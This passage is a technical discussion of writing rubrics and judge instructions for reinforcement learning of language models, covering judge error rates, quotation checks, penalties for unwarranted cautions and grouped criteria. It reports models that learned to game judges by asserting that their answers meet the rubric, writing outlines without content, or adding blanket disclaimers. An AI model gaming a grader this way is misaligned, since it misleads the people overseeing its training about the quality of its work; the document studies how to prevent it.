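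"States that" gives the judge less room to credit implied content than "addresses" or "shows awareness of". Rubric authors should also be careful with "such as" and "including". Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the judge that just one of the examples after such words could be enough, and *OPD Before RL* gave its training judge a similar rule. Under this rule, an answer that mentions only the wiring can meet the criterion "names risks such as collapse or hidden wiring". If the answer must mention collapse, the criterion should require that explicitly, without offering examples.

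### Error rates before and during training

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several possible judges with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked a criterion as met in 10.3% of its judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B in 4.8%. On science prompts, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. The rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, was 37.1% on medical prompts.

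These percentages are shares of all judgements, including those on criteria that the answer met. An author worried about undeserved points needs the error rate on unmet criteria, which is higher. The untrained model earned about 29% of the available weight on medical prompts. If that means roughly 70% of the criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 15% of those, and GPT-OSS-120B about 7%.

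Training makes a weak judge's errors more frequent, because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. It rose by about the same amount when the model being trained was two or four times as large. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge that seems tolerable when checked on answers from an untrained model may therefore be a poor choice for training.

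The panel is only a stand-in for human graders. On a separate set of answers labeled by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 on a 100-point measure, compared with 79.7 to 80.9). GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Replacing a weak judge is worth the money, but upgrading further may not bring the scores much closer to the experts' view.

### Asking the judge for a quotation

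A rubric author can also require the judge to quote the words that meet the criterion. If the judge has only inferred a flag, it should have nothing to quote. *OPD Before RL* (October 2026) tried this after one of its models learned to earn points by praising its own answers.

That model was first trained to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, and then trained with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. When asked for a physics derivation, it wrote that the derivation was there and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. An answer from the paper's preferred method, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648 out of 1 on the same question.

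A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers as containing claims of correctness. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore those claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for content without supplying it. The model's mean score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The preferred method's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of its answers, and the rest kept their original scores. This comparison therefore hardly tests whether the new instructions also lower the scores of sound answers.

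Nearly all of the drop in the first model's score came from the second grading, which lowered the score to 0.422. Checking the quotations removed only another 0.018. The new instructions combined the request for quotations with the warning about empty claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An author can get most of the benefit by rewriting the judge's instructions, before building software to check quotations.

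The inflated scores also left the model with less to learn from. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers to a prompt received full credit, so the rubric score did not distinguish between them. If a correction rubric gave full marks to every answer that mentioned safety, an answer that found the real error would score no higher than one that only mentioned safety.

In a second run, the model instead wrote instructions for an answer, such as "Provide a quantitative example", without following them. One such outline scored 30 out of 30. For a correction rubric, the equivalents would be "I have checked your plan for problems" and "consider any structural issues". Neither says that the wall supports the floor, so a judge that has to quote a sentence saying so should reject both.

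For its final comparisons, *OPD Before RL* used a stricter procedure in which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to copy each quotation exactly and give its line number. A script checked both. The judge could skip the quotation for a property of the whole answer, such as its organization. A correction rubric needs the same exception for clean prompts, because the judge has nothing to quote when an answer correctly flags nothing.

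Requiring the judge to quote the answer doesn't help if the criterion is too loose. For example, the judge can quote "Consider consulting a professional" as full support for "advises checking with a professional". The researchers also used the quoting judge only to grade finished answers, so we don't know whether a model trained with it would learn to get around it.

### Corrections too weak to earn points

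The strict criterion gives no credit for a generic caution. It is less clear how to score a correction that names the error but softens it. *Pushback in a Haystack* offers the best evidence because it labelled phrases within each answer instead of grading each answer as a whole. The labels separate explicit refutation ("is false") from indirect pushback, which softens or hedges the objection. They also separate praise for the statement from confirmation that it is at least partly true.

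The seven models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. When asked for sources, they typically included an explicit refutation in fewer than half of the answers that pushed back. The pushback was also easy to miss, because answers averaged 46.7 lines and only two or three of those lines contained it.

The study of readers' beliefs included 300 crowdworkers, with 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each participant read five answers to false statements, and rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading the answer. The researchers presented the task as choosing good search terms so that participants wouldn't look for errors. They randomly assigned each person to one kind of answer: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

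Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Indirect pushback did not, with or without affirmation before it. English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback and 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation. For German speakers, the figures were 28.6% and 43.8%. In both groups, explicit refutation still failed to convince readers more than half of the time.

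If a soft correction leaves most readers believing the error, there is little reason to give it half the points. When the rubric's author knows that the user is wrong, the criterion can require the response to say so directly and give no points for "some experts disagree". This also makes judging easier. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labelled the phrases, agreed with the English annotators more on explicit refutation (0.79 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on indirect pushback (0.66 and 0.69).

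But the study is a weak basis for a general rule. Each kind of answer had only about 25 readers per language, and their reactions varied widely. Repetition may also explain some of the difference, because answers with explicit refutation had to contain several such phrases, while those with only indirect pushback had at most two lines of it. The pattern was also different for Chinese speakers, whose beliefs shifted significantly only when the answer first affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly.

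There is also a good case for soft wording when the correction is doubtful. Every statement in the study was false, so bluntness was never a mistake, but real users are often right, or right enough. Suppose the user had said only that the wall runs across the middle of the house. Then "this wall is holding up the floor above" would be false in some houses. A better answer would be "This wall may be holding up the floor above, which could collapse without it. Check whether the joists rest on it before you cut."

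*Pushback in a Haystack* found that starting the model's answer with "Wait a minute" increased pushback against false statements, but in some cases it also increased objections to true ones. Training with a rubric that gives credit only for flat contradiction could encourage the same unwarranted objections.

The criterion can allow for doubt without accepting vagueness. "May be holding up the floor above" identifies a specific danger while leaving open whether it exists, which "Renovation can be dangerous" fails to do. When a correction is doubtful, the author can accept "may" or "if", as long as the answer names the specific risk and tells the user how to check for it. When the correction is certain, as with the marzipan in the nut-free dinner, the author can require a plain statement.

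### The ten requests under stricter criteria

Suppose the rubric writer revises the criteria for the ten invented requests so that a generic caution earns nothing on the two owed corrections or on two of the three advisable ones, but can still meet the third advisable criterion. The selective policy keeps all its points because its flags were already specific.

| Policy | Tasks | Owed (2 requests) | Advisable (3 requests) | Old total | New total |
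|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Blanket | 60 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 70 | 62 |
| Selective | 60 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 68 | 68 |

The blanket policy loses 8 of its 10 points for flags and drops below the selective policy. This assumes a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly accepts a generic caution with probability $f$, the blanket policy can expect another $2 \times 4f$ points from the owed corrections and $2 \times 2f$ from the two strict advisable criteria, for a total of

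$$62 + 12f.$$

It matches the selective policy's score at $f = 0.5$. Its expected score is 63.8 at $f = 0.15$, the rough estimate for GPT-4o-mini on unmet criteria, so the selective policy still ranks higher even with a fairly careless judge. That might change during long training with such a judge, since the policy would learn which cautions the judge accepts and $f$ would rise.

The blanket policy still beats the silent one by 2 points, so a model that can't find errors scores higher by adding a caution to every answer. Tightening the last advisable criterion would tie the two policies at 60. Any mistake by the judge would then put the blanket policy ahead again, because the rubric still deducts nothing for its five unwarranted flags.

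## Setting negative points for unwarranted flags

Stricter wording removes most of the credit for a generic caution, but it can't make the caution lower the score. For that, the rubric needs a negative criterion that deducts points for unwarranted flags. The rubric's author has to make the deduction large enough that adding cautions doesn't raise the score on average, but not so large that the model learns to keep quiet about real mistakes.

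### The break-even probability

Suppose a warranted flag (owed or advisable) earns $g$ points, an unwarranted one costs $c$ points, and silence earns 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the flag is warranted, given everything the model can tell from the request. The flag's expected value is $pg - (1-p)c$, so it pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

An advisable flag earns 2 points in the invented rubric, so $g = 2$ and the threshold is 0 if $c = 0$, 1/3 if $c = 1$ and 1/2 if $c = 2$. Setting $c = 0$ produced the blanket policy.

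The formula agrees with the earlier rule that a flag is worth having when $pL > c$, where $L$ is the loss if the mistake stands and $c$ is the reader's time and attention. If the penalty is $c$ and $g = L - c$, the expected value is $p(L-c) - (1-p)c = pL - c$.

The same threshold appears in work on software that offers help unasked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and decided whether to open the calendar. Horvitz assigns a value to each of the four combinations of whether the user wants the calendar and whether the program opens it, then finds the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. In the notation above, $g$ is how much better acting is than doing nothing when the user wants help, and $c$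 is how much better doing nothing is than acting when the user doesn't.

So $g$ includes the harm done by silence. The threshold is the same whether a rubric awards 4 points for an owed correction or deducts 4 for leaving it out. Horvitz also points out that the threshold rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help.

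### Sizing the penalty by the stakes

Only the ratio of $g$ to $c$ affects the threshold, and the stakes should set that ratio. The table gives some invented examples.

| What the flag would be about | $g$ | $c$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines that may react badly together | 18 | 2 | 0.10 |
| A non-refundable booking that may be for the wrong date | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| A training plan that may be too short | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
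| A film's release year, mentioned in passing | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

A single penalty for the whole rubric, say 2 points, is fine if the points for warranted flags vary with the stakes. If both are fixed, for example at $g = 2$ and $c = 2$, the model scores best by warning about the medicines only when a bad reaction is more likely than not, which is far too high a threshold.

An author who finds it easier to choose a threshold $t$ can compute the penalty from it as $c = g\,t/(1-t)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes this rule for factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. An unwarranted flag corresponds to a wrong answer, and silence to "I don't know".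 The paper notes that several large exams use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues want the test to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Without it, a cautious model and a bold one make different trade-offs between errors and unanswered questions, and neither is simply better. A trainer could do the same with a line such as "raise a concern only if you are at least 75% sure that it applies". But real users rarely write such lines, so the model also has to learn to infer the threshold from the request. That should be easier if the rubric's author gives similar requests similar ratios. Otherwise, the same caution can raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, with nothing in the requests to explain the difference.

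LookOut's third option was to ask the user. Asking is less valuable than acting when the user wants help, but less annoying when they don't, so Horvitz has two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a full correction earns 4 points if warranted and loses 4 if not, while a specific question, such as "Do the joists of the floor above rest on this wall?", earns 2 or loses 1. The question is then better than silence when $p$ is above 1/3, and the full correction is better than the question when $p$ is above 0.6. This is a better use of partial credit than giving points for a vague caution, because the question carries its own penalty. If the rubric gave the question 2 points and no penalty, every answer would include one.

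### When the judge makes mistakes

The threshold above assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge penalises only a share $d$ of the unwarranted flags, and wrongly penalises a share $e$ of the warranted ones, which still earn their $g$ points. A warranted flag is then worth $g - ec$ on average, and an unwarranted one costs $dc$, so the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{dc}{g - ec + dc}.$$

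With $g = 2$, $c = 2$, $d = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, the threshold is 1/2.8, or about 0.36. The author meant the model to flag only when it was more likely right than wrong, but flagging now raises its expected score whenever its chance of being right is above that threshold. Raising the penalty to $g/(d+e)$, or about 3.3 points, restores the intended threshold of 0.5.

That remedy stops working once $ec$ exceeds $g$, because even warranted flags then lose points on average and the best policy is to say nothing. With $e = 0.1$, a 2-point flag reaches that limit only at a penalty of 20 points. But graders disagree most about the advisable grade, and a judge that mistakes advisable flags for unwarranted ones might have an $e$ of 0.4. Then any penalty above 5 points makes a 2-point flag lose points on average. It is safer to penalise only flags that are clearly unwarranted and to let doubtful ones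 earn 0. The rubric's author can estimate $d$ and $e$ by having people label a sample of answers before training.

Wording matters as much for negative criteria as for positive ones. For the user who wants 200 grams of flour in cups, a criterion might read, "The answer includes a warning, a disclaimer or safety advice. A note that the result depends on how tightly the flour is packed does not count." The note is exempt because packing changes the number the user asked for.

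On a prompt that does contain an error, "any warning not listed above" would be a poor criterion for deducting points, because it would penalize a response that correctly warned of a live cable in the wall if the rubric's author had overlooked it. "A warning that would apply equally to any renovation" is narrower and still covers generic cautions.

Negative criteria also invite a mistake that positive ones don't, because the judge may report whether the answer is good instead of whether the fault is present. Mahmoud and colleagues thought this likely enough to include two worked examples in their grading instructions. In one, the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, so the judge should mark the criterion as not met. A judge that makes this mistake on a clean prompt deducts points from an answer that rightly flagged nothing.

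### The ten requests with a penalty

In the invented set of ten requests, the blanket policy raises five unwarranted flags, one on each request that needs none. A penalty of $c$ per unwarranted flag lowers its score to $70 - 5c$ under the original criteria and $62 - 5c$ under the stricter ones. The silent and selective policies raise no unwarranted flags, so their scores stay the same.

| Penalty | Silent | Selective | Blanket, original criteria | Blanket, stricter criteria |
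|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 68 | 65 | 57 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 | 60 | 52 |

Under the original criteria, any penalty above 0.4 points puts the blanket policy below the selective one. The penalty must exceed 2 points to put it below the silent policy, which matters for a model that can't yet find errors and has to choose between generic cautions and silence. Under the stricter criteria, 0.4 points is enough to put the blanket policy below the silent one, at least with a perfect judge. If the judge accepts 15% of generic cautions under the stricter criteria and catches only half of the unwarranted flags, the blanket policy's expected score is $63.8 - 2.5c$, and the penalty must exceed about 1.5 points to put it below the silent policy.

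These figures depend on how many clean requests the set contains. With $n$ of them, under the original criteria, the penalty must exceed $2/n$ points to rank the blanket policy below the selective one, and $10/n$ points to rank it below the silent one. If only one of the five clean requests remained, those thresholds would be 2 and 10 points. If none remained, no penalty would work, because the blanket policy would never raise an unwarranted flag. This is a practical risk for correction rubrics, because people who collect prompts for them naturally look for users who have made mistakes.

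The rubric author also has to decide whether to deduct points for each unwarranted flag or once per answer. In the hiking example, the policy gained 4 points on average from ten warnings, about eight of which matched nothing. A penalty of $c$ for each warning that matches nothing changes this to $4 - 8c$, so any penalty above half a point removes the gain. A single deduction per answer would have to exceed 4 points to do the same, and unwarranted flags after the first would add no further penalty. Penalizing each flag requires a judge that can count them. With a yes-or-no judge, the author can approximate this with two or three negative criteria, such as one for at least one unwarranted flag and another for at least three.

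### What GRPO does to the size of the penalty

So far the size of the penalty has determined which policy scores highest, but in GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of that size entirely.

Take a clean prompt and a group of answers that are equally good, except that a share $h$ of them contain an unwarranted flag. If the answers without the flag score $b$, those with it score $b - c$. The group's mean is $b - hc$ and its standard deviation is $c\sqrt{h(1-h)}$. The advantage of an answer with the flag is therefore

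$$A = \frac{-(1-h)\,c}{c\sqrt{h(1-h)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}}.$$

The penalty cancels out, so if 4 of 16 answers contain the flag, each of them has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others has +0.58, whether the penalty is a tenth of a point or ten points. Likewise, $g$ cancels out on a prompt where the flag earns points.

This undermines the choice of ratios. Suppose a flag is warranted in one third of a set of high-stakes requests, and the policy cannot tell which. With $g = 8$ and $c = 2$ the threshold is 0.2, so the policy should flag. But each prompt that warrants a flag now pushes the policy towards flagging as hard as each of the others pushes it away, and there are twice as many of the others, so training would teach it not to flag. In this extreme case the threshold is 1/2 regardless of the points. To get back to 0.2, the author would have to include the prompts that warrant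 a flag $g/c = 4$ times as often.

For the same reason, the share of clean prompts matters more than the size of the penalty. Under the original criteria, a generic caution gains points on five of the ten prompts and loses points on the other five. For a policy that adds cautions at random, the effects on training cancel, and raising $c$ doesn't help. With only one clean prompt, the caution would gain on five prompts and lose on one, and the policy would learn to add it everywhere, even with a penalty well above the 2 points calculated earlier. Under the stricter criteria, it gains on one and loses on five. As a working rule, clean prompts should outnumber those on which a generic caution can still earn points.

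Real answers to the same prompt differ in more than their flags, which restores some of the penalty's effect. Suppose the other criteria give the scores a standard deviation of 4 points, and half of the answers contain an unwarranted flag that is unrelated to their quality. The gap in advantage between answers without the flag and answers with it is then $c/\sqrt{16 + c^2/4}$.

| Penalty | Gap in advantage | Effect of 1 point on any other criterion |
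|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 1.79 | 0.11 |

When a penalty is small compared with the ordinary spread of scores, its effect is almost proportional to its size, so penalties set in proportion to the stakes keep roughly the same ratios in their effects. Beyond that range, each added point has less effect, and the rest of the rubric counts for less. At 16 points, a difference in how well the answer does the task counts for less than half as much as it does at 1 point. If the developers don't divide by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty has its full effect.

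A penalty has no effect if every answer in the group contains the flag, because they all lose the same points and the comparison cancels the deduction. Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt, as did the medical runs discussed below. If a policy adds a flag to 95% of its answers on clean prompts, every answer will be flagged in about 44% of groups of that size. At 99%, this rises to about 85% of groups. It is therefore better to include the penalty from the start than to add it once the habit has formed.

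### Subtracting points or crediting restraint

There are two common ways to include negative criteria in a score between 0 and 1. HealthBench subtracts the penalty from the points earned and divides the result by the positive points available. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for avoiding the fault, as described earlier.

Suppose an answer earns 8 of 10 positive points, and the rubric has a 3-point penalty for unwarranted flags. Under subtraction, the answer scores 0.80 without such a flag and (8 − 3)/10 = 0.50 with one, a gap of 0.30. Under avoidance credit, it scores (8 + 3)/13 = 0.85 without the flag and 8/13 = 0.62 with one, a gap of 0.23.

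The second method shrinks every difference between scores on a given prompt by the same factor, here 10/13. The order and relative spacing of the answers stay the same, so GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation treats both methods identically. The choice matters when someone averages scores over prompts or trains without that division, because a prompt with many negative points then counts for less.

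Avoidance credit also inflates scores. An empty answer to this prompt would earn 3/13, or 0.23, for what it leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers both ways, and their model improved from 0.212 to 0.308 under subtraction and from 0.474 to 0.539 under avoidance credit. Avoidance credit made the model look much better but made its improvement look smaller.

Subtracting points for flags can produce negative scores, which should stay in the training reward even though they are awkward on a leaderboard. Replacing them with zero hides differences between the answers the penalty is meant to discourage. Suppose a clean prompt offers 6 points for the task and the penalty is 2 points per unwarranted flag. An answer that earns all 6 task points scores 0 with three flags, −4 with five and −14 with ten. If negative scores are replaced with zero, all three answers score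 0, and the model gains nothing by cutting ten flags to three. The effect is worse if the model is bad at the task. An answer that earns only 1 task point loses 1 point instead of 2 for its first flag, and nothing for any further flags.

### How negative criteria have fared

The most direct test found no effect. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics in which each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Pitfalls are common or serious errors that an answer should avoid. In one comparison, the team trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 37.2% both with the full rubrics and with the pitfalls left out.

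Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at writing pitfalls because doing so means predicting how another model will fail. That is plausible and would explain why the criteria had no effect, but there are other possible reasons. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives credit too easily. The team worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and gave credit when the judge agreed. A lenient judge will agree nearly every time, and a criterion that every answer meets can't affect training. HealthBench may also have missed an improvement, because most of its weight is on what an answer contains, so a model that learned to leave out needless warnings would gain little.

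A negative weight doesn't necessarily discourage caveats. In one of the team's published examples, a question about a dose of sodium bicarbonate, the pitfall "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" deducts one point for omitting a warning. The warning may well be needed here, but a rubric full of such pitfalls would increase the number of caveats.

Another example, from chemistry, is also worth −1 point but says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. A bad answer meets the first criterion and a good answer meets the second, so no single scoring rule for pitfalls handles both correctly. The team wrote the rubrics for the comparison separately, and they may not have this fault. An author who generates negative criteria with a language model should still check that they are worded consistently, so that bad answers meet all of them or good answers do.

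In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and found that it had begun to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to get a higher score from the judge. They added two criteria to every prompt. One required the response to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other required its last sentence to be complete. The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single such remark was enough to lose the whole reward.

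He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that boasts and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. They base this on reading answers and give no counts. Self-praise is also easier to penalise than an unwarranted caveat, because it is never useful and a judge can recognise it without understanding the request. The closest equivalent for a correction rubric is the stock disclaimer, and a criterion against that might work equally well. A specific warning that happens not to apply would be much harder to penalise.

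Every weight in the training data for the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues was positive, so the run's fall of 6.3 percentage points on constraint criteria does not show that penalties failed. The model earned points for avoiding a fault, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", and if it committed the fault, it only missed those points.

The fall also lowered the model's total score by only about 0.3 points, far less than disclaimers added. If the two conflicted, the total score would favor adding the disclaimer. We can't tell from this how a penalty worth more points would perform, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave targeted negative criteria to future work.

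In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, new weights that included a small penalty for needless tests didn't help, but the single criterion about scope and suitability did. Broad criteria may work better than specific ones when the author can't predict the fault, though they also give the judge more room for error. None of these experiments specifically penalised unwarranted warnings, so the case for doing so still depends mainly on the arithmetic.

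### Penalties that teach silence

A penalty can be too large. The selective policy in the invented example never raises a false alarm, which is unrealistic. Suppose it finds the same errors but also flags two of the five clean requests. It then scores $68 - 2c$, which is lower than the silent policy's score when the penalty $c$ is above 4 points. A model trained under that rubric would score higher if it stopped flagging, even though this would eliminate half of the owed corrections along with the false alarms.

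Current models may already leave out too many corrections they should make. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 false statements from 21 fields and gave each one to eight models twice, once on its own and once as part of a routine task with some background and a specification of the output. The table shows how often four of the models corrected the statements. The last column is the share of statements that a model corrected when shown them alone but went along with in the task.

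| Model | Statement alone | Inside a task | Correction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The task versions included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited commentary, so the models were partly doing as they were told. Each statement also had up to ten task versions, so the results may be closer to a worst case than an average. Even so, the differences between models are large, and a rubric shouldn't further discourage corrections in a model that already omits nine in ten under mild pressure.

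Chen and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 statements that it corrected in one setting and accepted in the other. The false words had about the same perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, in both settings (a correlation of 0.96). They conclude that the model registers the error even when it doesn't act on it. When they shifted its activations in the direction associated with correcting, it corrected 58.2% of the statements, up from none. If they are right, a model's failure to flag a statement is poor evidence that it had no grounds to, and a heavy penalty would reinforce silence in cases where the model could have made the correction.

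The *RPCBench* results suggest that unwarranted flags are rare before training on a correction rubric. Together, the two studies imply that the penalty is needed to stop cautions from multiplying once flags earn points, not to make an ordinary model less cautious. This favors starting with a modest penalty and many clean prompts. If owed corrections become less frequent during training, the author should first lower the penalty or raise $g$.

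Penalizing caveats too heavily can also make a model sound more certain than it should. A judge that searches for hedging may not distinguish a caveat about the user's plan from one about the model's own knowledge, but the second kind is sometimes the most useful sentence in the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth may score such an admission below an answer that contains errors. A negative criterion that counts every "may" and "I'm not sure" would further discourage models from admitting uncertainty. The criterion should penalize "this information may not be accurate" at the foot of every answer, but not "I'm not sure whether this applies to the slow-release tablets", which tells the reader what to check.

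## Caps, conditions and grouped criteria

Negative points penalize unwarranted flags. The rubric's author can also limit the points that flags earn by capping the total, attaching a condition, or grouping criteria so that a response earns points only if it meets all of them.

### A cap on flag points

If an answer meets flag criteria with weights $w_k$, a cap $C$ replaces their sum with

$$F = \min\left(C, \sum_k w_k s_k\right).$$

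In the hiking example, the policy adds ten warnings, each with a 0.2 chance of earning 2 points, and gains 4 points on average. If advisable flags can earn at most 2 points per answer, the policy earns 2 points if at least one warning matches, so its expected gain falls to $2(1 - 0.8^{10})$, or about 1.8 points. That is slightly less than the 2 points it could expect from looking for an owed correction and finding it half the time.

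The cap doesn't shorten the list, because each extra warning still raises the chance that one of them matches. The tenth adds only about 0.05 points, but it carries no penalty, so a policy that maximises its expected score still includes it. Under a stricter rule, the judge marks only the first advisable flag. The expected gain then falls to 0.4 points however long the list is, and the policy does best by putting the warning most likely to match first. Owed corrections need their own criteria outside the cap, or an answer that catches two serious errors would get credit for only one.

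A smoother version, often called saturation, gives each additional flag fewer points than the last, such as 2, then 1, then 0.5. It has the same weakness, because the first flag still earns full points.

A limit of one flag per answer doesn't change the blanket policy's score in the ten invented requests, because the policy adds only one caution to each answer. It still scores 70, 2 points above the selective policy. Reducing the points for each flag doesn't change the order either. If an advisable flag earns $a$ points, the blanket policy scores $64 + 3a$ and the selective policy $64 + 2a$, so the blanket policy scores higher for any $a$ above zero.

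Capping flags across requests instead, for example by deducting points when more than half of a model's answers contain one, has no effect in GRPO if the deduction applies to every answer to a prompt, because it cancels out. If it applies only to the answers with unwarranted flags, it is the same as the penalty in the previous section.

*AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises its rubric during training, uses another kind of cap. Its instructions limit the total reward from the new weights to 5, but cautions can still take up any share of that total.

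### Flag points with a condition

A condition withholds flag points unless the answer gets something more important right. If $T$ is the score for the task and $F$ the flag points, the answer scores

$$r = T + gF,$$

where $g$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Rubric writers often intend a criterion to be a condition for credit without building that into the score. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to label a criterion essential if its "omission invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, an answer can miss such a criterion and still make up the points on other criteria.

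Credit for a caveat can depend on the answer doing the main task. This stops a model from making up for a bad answer with caveats. A reply that warns the would-be marathon runner about injuries but contains no usable plan would earn nothing for the warning. The condition doesn't affect the blanket policy, which completes all ten tasks and so keeps its 70 points.

A condition on the owed correction works better. In the shopping list example, an answer earns 2 points for any caution about the dinner and 2 more for naming the almonds. Suppose the first 2 points count only if the answer also names the almonds. The generic line about allergens then scores 6, the same as no warning, while the specific correction still scores 10. The blanket policy loses 4 points on the two owed corrections and falls to 66, below the selective policy's 68. It keeps its 6 points from the advisable requests, because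 no correction is owed there and the condition doesn't apply.

The condition also changes what a weak model learns. Without it, when none of the four sampled answers caught the almonds, training reinforced the one with the generic line. With the condition, all four score 6 and training reinforces none of them. The model still doesn't learn the correction from that prompt, but it no longer learns to give the generic line instead.

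### Criteria that count only together

Grouping makes the condition mutual. A group with total weight $W$ earns

$$G = W \prod_k s_k,$$

which is $W$ if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise.

For the user who plans to remove a wall that holds up the floor above, a rubric might give an answer 2 points for saying what the wall supports, 1 for saying that the floor could sag or collapse, and 1 for placing a warning before the list of tools. The last criterion is too loose because a generic caution can meet it.

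| Answer | Weighted sum | Last two count only if the first is met | All three grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic caution above the list | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full warning below the list | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Full warning above the list | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both changes fix the loose criterion. Grouping also treats a misplaced warning as missing. That may be right when someone is about to knock down a wall, but it seems too harsh for a shopping list, which the user will probably read to the end before going out.

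A group can also contain an absence-based criterion. For the flour conversion, the author could group "gives the correct number of cups" with "contains no warning or safety advice" and award 6 points only if the response meets both. An unwarranted flag then loses all 6 points, including the credit for a correct conversion. If warranted flags earn 2 points, the break-even probability is 6/(2+6), or 0.75. The author sets this threshold unintentionally when weighting the task.

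The table applies these rules to the ten requests. The last column shows a selective policy that also raises false alarms on two of the five clean requests.

| Rule | Silent | Blanket | Selective | Selective with two false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 60 | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| At most one flag counts per answer | 60 | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Flags count only if the task is done | 60 | 70 | 68 | 68 |
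| Generic caution counts on owed requests only with the correction | 60 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Task grouped with "no warning" on clean requests | 60 | 40 | 68 | 56 |

Grouping on clean requests easily defeats the blanket policy, but it also ranks a policy that finds real errors below one that flags nothing. Advisable flags shouldn't be grouped with the task either, because an answer that left one out would also lose the points for the task, which would in effect make the flag owed.

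### How ProRubric forms its groups

ProRubric is the remedy that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes for the weighted sum. It rewrites each rubric once, before training:

1. A language model sorts the prompt's criteria, typically 20 to 30 of them, into two to five groups. Each criterion belongs to exactly one. For medical questions, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go.
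2. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group however good the rest of the answer is.
3. The group gets the summed weight of its criteria, with any negative weights counted as positive.
4. A script checks that no criterion is missing or duplicated, repairs what it can and drops rubrics that still fail.

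If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ (for a negative criterion, when it avoids the fault), and $I_k$ is the $k$-th group, the score is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|.$$

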